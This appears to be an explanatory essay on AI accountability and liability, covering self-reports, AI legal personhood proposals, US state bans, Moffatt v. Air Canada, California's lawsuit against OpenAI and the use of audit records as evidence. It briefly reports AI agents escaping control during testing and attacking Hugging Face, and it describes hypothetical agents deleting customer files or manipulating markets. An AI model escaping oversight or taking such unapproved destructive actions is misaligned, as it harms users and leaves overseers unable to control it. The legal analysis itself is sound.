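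A forum also needs to know whether an explanation is true. Regulators could read and judge Cruise's record, but it was false, and prosecutors charged the company over it. An auditor should treat a model's rationales as leads and check them against other evidence. For example, if a model's stated reason for rejecting an applicant is lack of experience, the auditor can add two years of experience to the application and see whether the decision changes.

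### An account or only evidence?

Even if a model could report on itself with perfect accuracy, that would not by itself make it morally responsible for its decisions. Suppose a lender's model accurately reported that it had rejected an applicant mainly because of her postcode. The report would be very useful to an investigator, as a flight recorder is after a crash, but nobody thinks the recorder is responsible for the crash. List describes a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box" that would record a robot's sensor readings and internal states to help investigators in this way.

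The applicant also wants to know why the lender allowed its software to use postcodes, whether that was fair and what will change. The model could offer opinions, but it did not make that decision and cannot commit the lender to a new policy. Even its promises about its own behaviour may mean little, because the next applicant may deal with a copy that has no record of them and the lender can replace the model at any time.

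A true self-report from a current system is therefore evidence. It becomes part of an account when a person or organisation adopts it, defends the decision and accepts the consequences. *Can AI be Accountable?* describes a similar arrangement, in which a forum questions a responsible party about an AI system and any sanctions can lead to changes in the system.

This could change. A future system might remember its commitments, revise its conduct because someone had shown that it was wrong, and control resources to repair harm. When such a system explained its conduct, it would come closer to answering for it, even if no one had settled whether the system was conscious.

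### Does blaming the machine excuse people?

Calling a machine responsible could make it easier to use the computer as a scapegoat, as Nissenbaum warned. List shares this concern and writes that nobody should escape the consequences of a harmful act because "the algorithm did it".

His reply resembles Pettit's point about organisations: a machine's responsibility would add to that of people. People would still be responsible for designing or operating the system, or for authorising it as owners or regulators. One party's responsibility need not reduce another's. If two people plan a robbery together, each can be fully to blame.

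The reply is philosophically sound, but people may not reason this way. In the autonomous weapon study, participants partly excused the humans who worked with the weapon. A company that says its agent "decided" to do something may also be partly excused, without making any argument.

List would permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they are fit to be held responsible or if someone else takes on full responsibility for them. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that requiring moral machines is too demanding, given the technical difficulties and the other ways to check an AI system's quality. It adds that agreements to transfer responsibility can work only by applying independently justified rules for groups. If so, regulators can make organisations answer for AI without deciding whether machines are moral agents.

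An organisation can take the same approach in its own investigations. A report on a harmful act by an agent can describe the agent's goals, its plan and the reasons it gave, because these help to explain what happened. The report should also identify who chose the goals, who gave the agent access and who could have stopped it. If the report's only remedy is to retrain the agent, the investigators probably stopped too early.

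## Can an algorithm be legally responsible?

Under current law, people and companies answer for what AI systems do, but some lawyers and researchers have proposed changing that. Legislators could make AI systems legal persons, as they have done with companies, without deciding whether the systems deserve blame.

### What a legal person is

A legal person has rights and duties, and can usually own property, sue and be sued in its own name. Chopra and White, who have written on the legal status of software agents, point out that some legal persons, such as companies and children, may need others to act for them. A company cannot sign a lease, so a director signs it, but the company owes the rent. If the company runs out of money, the landlord generally cannot collect from its shareholders.

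Legal personhood does not require a body or a conscience. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, notes that ships and municipalities are legal persons and describes two theories of what that means. On the orthodox theory, a legal person is anything the law gives rights or duties, so almost anything could be one. On the bundle theory, personhood is a cluster of separate elements, such as fundamental rights and the capacity to be held liable, and an entity can have some without others. For example, a baby can inherit a house but cannot sell it, and a company can own a house but cannot vote.

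A legislature could therefore let an AI system hold money and be sued without giving it a right to free speech or calling it a moral agent. Raji and colleagues described a rule that a legislature could change when they wrote that algorithms are not legal agents, so that claim needs a different defence from the claim about moral agency.

### Proposals for AI personhood

Solum (1992), in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, imagined an AI system that manages property for someone else's benefit. It begins by advising a human trustee, gradually makes nearly all the decisions, and finally replaces the human to save on fees. To the objection that the system could not compensate the beneficiaries if it mismanaged their property, Solum answered that it could carry insurance. To the objection that it might lack judgement when something unexpected happened, he answered that this would depend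 on how capable such systems became. He called the question "only theoretical" because no program at the time had the necessary abilities. That reason has weakened now that agents carry out long tasks without supervision.

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a special legal status for robots "in the long run". Under this status, the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The Parliament's list of options also included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. More than 150 experts signed an open letter against electronic personhood the following year, and the Commission never proposed it. In 2020 the Parliament said that any new liability rules should start by making clear that AI systems have no legal personality.

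More recent proposals treat personhood as a set of tools. Leibo and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, describe it as a bundle of obligations that a society can take apart and reassemble for different purposes. One of their cases is an agent that causes harm and has no owner, which they compare to a ship. If a ship's owner is out of reach, a claimant can sue the ship directly, and a court can seize and sell it to pay the claim.

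The comparison with ships suits cases like the matplotlib agent, whose operator remained unidentified for more than a week. But a ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time. An agent can be copied easily, so seizing one copy would neither compensate the victim nor stop the others. The remedy would work only if the agent controlled something worth seizing, such as a cryptocurrency account. A legislature could also let courts freeze that account without making the agent a legal person, much as lawsuits against ships can be seen as a way to reach absent owners.

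Yampolskiy (2018) describes an argument by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern that software could gain something close to personhood without any new law. A founder would set up a limited liability company, write rules that require it to follow the software's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving it with no members. The company would be the legal person, but the software would control its money. Lawyers disagree about whether state laws allow a company to continue with no members.

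In *AI as Legal Persons*, Novelli, Floridi and colleagues (2024) think courts are unlikely to grant AI systems legal personhood without explicit legislation, although some scholars believe they could. The systems would first have to become established in practice by taking part in social and digital institutions over a long period. The chapter considers what might happen with agents over the next 5 to 20 years and notes that regulators, especially in the EU, generally resist the idea of AI personhood.

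### The case against

The 2017 article by Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, on which Raji and colleagues relied, accepts that legislators have the tools to make AI systems legal persons, and argues that they should not use them. Its reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Legislators should create a new kind of legal person only if doing so serves the people the law already protects, or protects something else with a strong moral claim.
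2. Present AI systems have no strong moral claim of their own.
3. A legal person that harms others must be able to compensate them or respond to sanctions.
4. An AI system has no assets unless someone provides them, and does not fear losing them.
5. Making it liable would therefore leave victims with a defendant that cannot pay, and protect the people who built or used it.

The collapse of the International Tin Council shows how this can happen with an organisation. Governments set up the council to stabilise tin prices, and it was a legal person separate from them. In 1985 it ran out of money, owing banks and metal brokers hundreds of millions of pounds. Britain's highest court ruled in 1989 that the member governments were not liable for its debts. The creditors later settled for part of what they had lost.

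Companies also shield their owners, but a company has directors whom a court can question, disqualify or, for some offences, imprison. *People and Persons* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) makes the related point that companies consist at least partly of living people, while AI is built from the remains of past human communication. If the law allowed a company to move its riskiest work into an AI "person" with no directors, courts would lose these powers over the people behind the work.

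The argument is persuasive against making an AI system the only party liable. It is weaker against making the system liable alongside its owner, because the victim would then lose nothing. But the victim would gain only if the system had money that the owner did not.

### Would insurance or capital solve the problem?

Supporters of personhood can reply that the law could require an AI system with legal personhood to hold minimum capital or carry insurance. How well this protects people depends on how much of the possible loss the capital or insurance would cover.

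Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a loss of $10 million. A safeguard that costs $50,000 a year would halve that chance and so prevent an average of $100,000 in losses each year. A company that had to pay for the whole loss would have a financial reason to buy the safeguard.

Now suppose the agent is a separate legal person with $1 million in capital, and its backers can lose no more than that. The safeguard would then save them an average of only $10,000 a year, so they would be better off without it. Victims of an accident would also receive only 10% of their compensation.

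Requiring $10 million in capital would restore the incentive, but nobody knows in advance how much damage a general-purpose agent could do. Full insurance would also work if the insurer could tell whether the agent had the safeguard and cut the premium by $100,000 if it did. That is difficult for new systems with little claims history. Losses may also arrive together, because thousands of agents can share one model and fail in the same way on the same day. An insurer might therefore limit or refuse cover, and the shortfall would return.

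Even if such insurance were available, it would not require AI systems to be legal persons. Car owners must carry insurance, although cars are not legal persons. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates people hurt by a self-driving car and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. A legislature could require companies that operate AI agents to carry similar insurance. This would answer the objection that an AI with legal personhood could not pay compensation, but it would also remove much of the reason for granting personhood.

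### Could a court convict an AI system?

Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch take the idea of criminal liability for AI systems seriously in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They focus on cases where a system does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no human is criminally to blame. For example, trading software might learn to manipulate a market even though its developers took care to prevent this.

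Abbott and Sarch think punishing an algorithmic system would be coherent. Courts already convict companies by attributing employees' intentions to the company, and they could develop similar rules for machines. Punishing a system could express society's condemnation of what happened. It could also deter developers and owners, who would lose something valuable if a court ordered the system's destruction.

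Abbott and Sarch nevertheless prefer other remedies. Convicting machines would require giving them legal personhood and could encourage people to think that machines have rights. It might also draw attention away from the humans involved. They recommend modest additions to the criminal law for people who develop or use AI carelessly, possibly with a named person responsible for each system. For the remaining cases, they recommend wider civil liability. A fine costs a model's owner money, as destroying the model would, and a court can impose a fine without deciding what the model intended.

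### What courts and legislatures have decided

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal considered the idea that a chatbot might be legally responsible for what it tells customers. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying his ticket. The airline then refused him the discount because, according to another page on its site, it did not give bereavement discounts after travel.

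In Moffatt v. Air Canada, the airline argued before a British Columbia small claims tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal applied existing law, though its decisions do not bind other courts.

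Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that someone else shares the fault. Matthias's argument about unpredictable machines could therefore still come up in a Californian court, as evidence about what a careful company could have foreseen.

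#### State bans on personhood

Several US states have gone further and passed or proposed laws that rule out AI personhood. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine such states. The table adds later developments.

| State | Measure | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | AI "shall not be granted personhood" | Law since 2022 |
| North Dakota | General definition of "person", with no outright ban | Law since 2023 |
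| Utah | No government body may grant or recognise AI personhood | Law since 2024, under challenge in court |
| Tennessee | "Person" in the state code excludes AI, software and machines | Law since April |
| Oklahoma | AI systems are not persons and cannot hold legal rights | Passed the House 94–2, stalled in the Senate |
| Missouri, Ohio, South Carolina, Washington | Various bans on personhood or declarations that AI is not conscious | Bills pending in June |
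| Kentucky | AI is not a person or a shield from criminal liability | Proposed in September |

Liebman explains that legislators amended North Dakota's bill from a ban into a definition. Tennessee's House passed its bill 93 to 2, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that the Oklahoma bill's sponsor may bring back some of his ideas. In Missouri, the White House intervened against a bill that combined a personhood ban with limits on deepfake videos, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP*.

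Sponsors have given very different reasons for these measures. The Idaho sponsor warned of orangutans with legal rights and brothels staffed by robots. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) mentions robot chief executives and attempts to run AI systems for public office. Oklahoma's sponsor wanted to prevent companies from shifting responsibility for accidents "onto the AI". James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that Kentucky's proposal, from Democratic representative Adrielle Camuel, has a similar aim.

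The Regulatory Review objects that the bans have no expiry date and no procedure for responding to new science about machine consciousness, and suggests that legislators should have to renew them after ten years. This safeguard is reasonable if personhood is meant to protect beings with experiences. It matters less for liability, since companies are legal persons and have no experiences.

The bans also do little for someone whom an AI system has harmed. They prevent the system itself from being a defendant, but it had no money to pay damages. A rejected job applicant in Tennessee still has to prove a case against the employer or its supplier. AB 316 helps more directly because it removes an argument that a company might actually use. The reach of a ban is also unclear under the bundle theory. If Utah let courts seize money from an agent with no known owner, a judge might have to decide whether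 that alone amounted to personhood.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's wider testing practices. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC, not any agent or model. Bonta told reporters he rejected the idea of passing "the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

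The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and unpredictable, removed safeguards from the versions it tested, and ran them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. The state argues that OpenAI could have foreseen an attack of this kind. It does not have to show that anyone could have predicted this particular attack on this company.

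California is suing OpenAI under its Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits it made from them. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the competition law (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). If a court found 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. A court could count many more, for example by treating each misleading statement to a customer as a violation, but an order to change how OpenAI tests models could cost the company far more than the penalties.

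OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI could cite the fact that other companies face the same problem as evidence that its precautions were normal for the industry, but the state could also cite it as evidence that the danger was well known.

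No court has yet ruled on the allegations, and much of the case will depend on OpenAI's internal records. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies. It also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, while Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. The two sides already disagree about how much OpenAI has handed over. The state says it received mostly public information and redacted messages in response to its subpoenas.

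### Four routes to a company

An injured person can seek compensation from a company through several legal routes. These routes differ in what the person must prove, and so in how much an internal audit matters.

| Route | What the injured person must show | Main difficulty with AI | How an audit record can matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care, and this caused a foreseeable kind of harm | There may be no settled standard of care | It can show careful testing, or a known risk that nobody fixed |
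| Product liability | A defect in the product caused the harm | Courts and laws differ on whether software is a product | It can show that a safer design was available, or that the company tested and rejected it for good reasons |
| Vicarious liability | An employee or agent did wrong while working for the company | An AI system is not an employee in law | It can show who used the system and what task the company had authorised |
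| Strict liability | The company's activity or product caused the harm | Usually applies only to certain dangerous activities or where a law imposes it | It matters less for fault, but can show the cause and who else contributed |

Negligence is the most widely available basis for liability, and it rewards companies that take care. But it puts a heavy burden on victims, who rarely know how a company tested its system. Vicarious liability could ease that burden if courts treated an AI system's action as they would the same action by an employee. Present law generally requires a human or corporate wrongdoer, so it mattered in *Mobley v. Workday* that the alleged agent was a software company and not the software.

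Product liability is becoming easier to use against software companies. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, in products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for death, injury and damage to private property, but not for losing a job opportunity. In New Jersey, a bill introduced in October 2026 and still in committee would treat chatbots as consumer products. Giella (2026) writes in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* that providers could be liable for a user's injury even if they had taken all reasonable care.

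Under strict liability, a company pays for harm whether or not it knew of the fault, so it has less reason to fear written findings and gains by finding faults early. But strict liability can also make developers abandon products that mostly benefit other people, which is a reason to reserve it for systems that can do serious damage.

### Audit records as evidence

Suppose a company uses a software agent to tidy its customers' stored files. In March, internal auditors find that the agent can delete files without approval, and they recommend a confirmation step that would take two days to build. The responsible manager postpones it until after a launch. In May, the agent deletes a customer's archive.

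In a negligence case, the March report would be very damaging because it shows that the company foresaw the harm and had a cheap way to prevent it. In a product liability case, it could show that a safer design was feasible. A US jury might also award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, if it concluded that the manager had knowingly disregarded the danger.

Now suppose that the company added the confirmation step in March and repeated the test, but the agent still lost the archive in May because of an unrelated fault in a supplier's storage system. The same audit would help the company by showing that it looked for dangers and acted on what it found. The agent's logs could also help the company recover its costs from the supplier.

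Having no records doesn't reliably protect a company either. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the tribunal found that it hadn't taken reasonable care. A company can also be negligent for failing to discover a risk that a reasonable company would have found. Under the EU directive, if a company refuses to disclose relevant evidence a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Destroying records to keep them from a court can bring separate penalties.

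Plaintiffs will look for evidence of what managers knew. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings about ChatGPT. If those warnings exist in writing, their dates and recipients could matter as much as their content. A warning recorded in board minutes is stronger evidence of what the chief executive knew than one that stayed with a single engineer.

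Under US evidence rules, a plaintiff generally cannot use a repair made after an accident to prove that the company was negligent, because lawmakers did not want to discourage repairs. Courts disagree about whether this protection extends to the investigation that led to the repair, and it does not cover an audit from before the accident. Auditors should therefore record why the company postponed or rejected a recommendation. If the manager had postponed the confirmation step because it would have locked customers out of their files, a record of that reason might have persuaded a court that the delay was reasonable.
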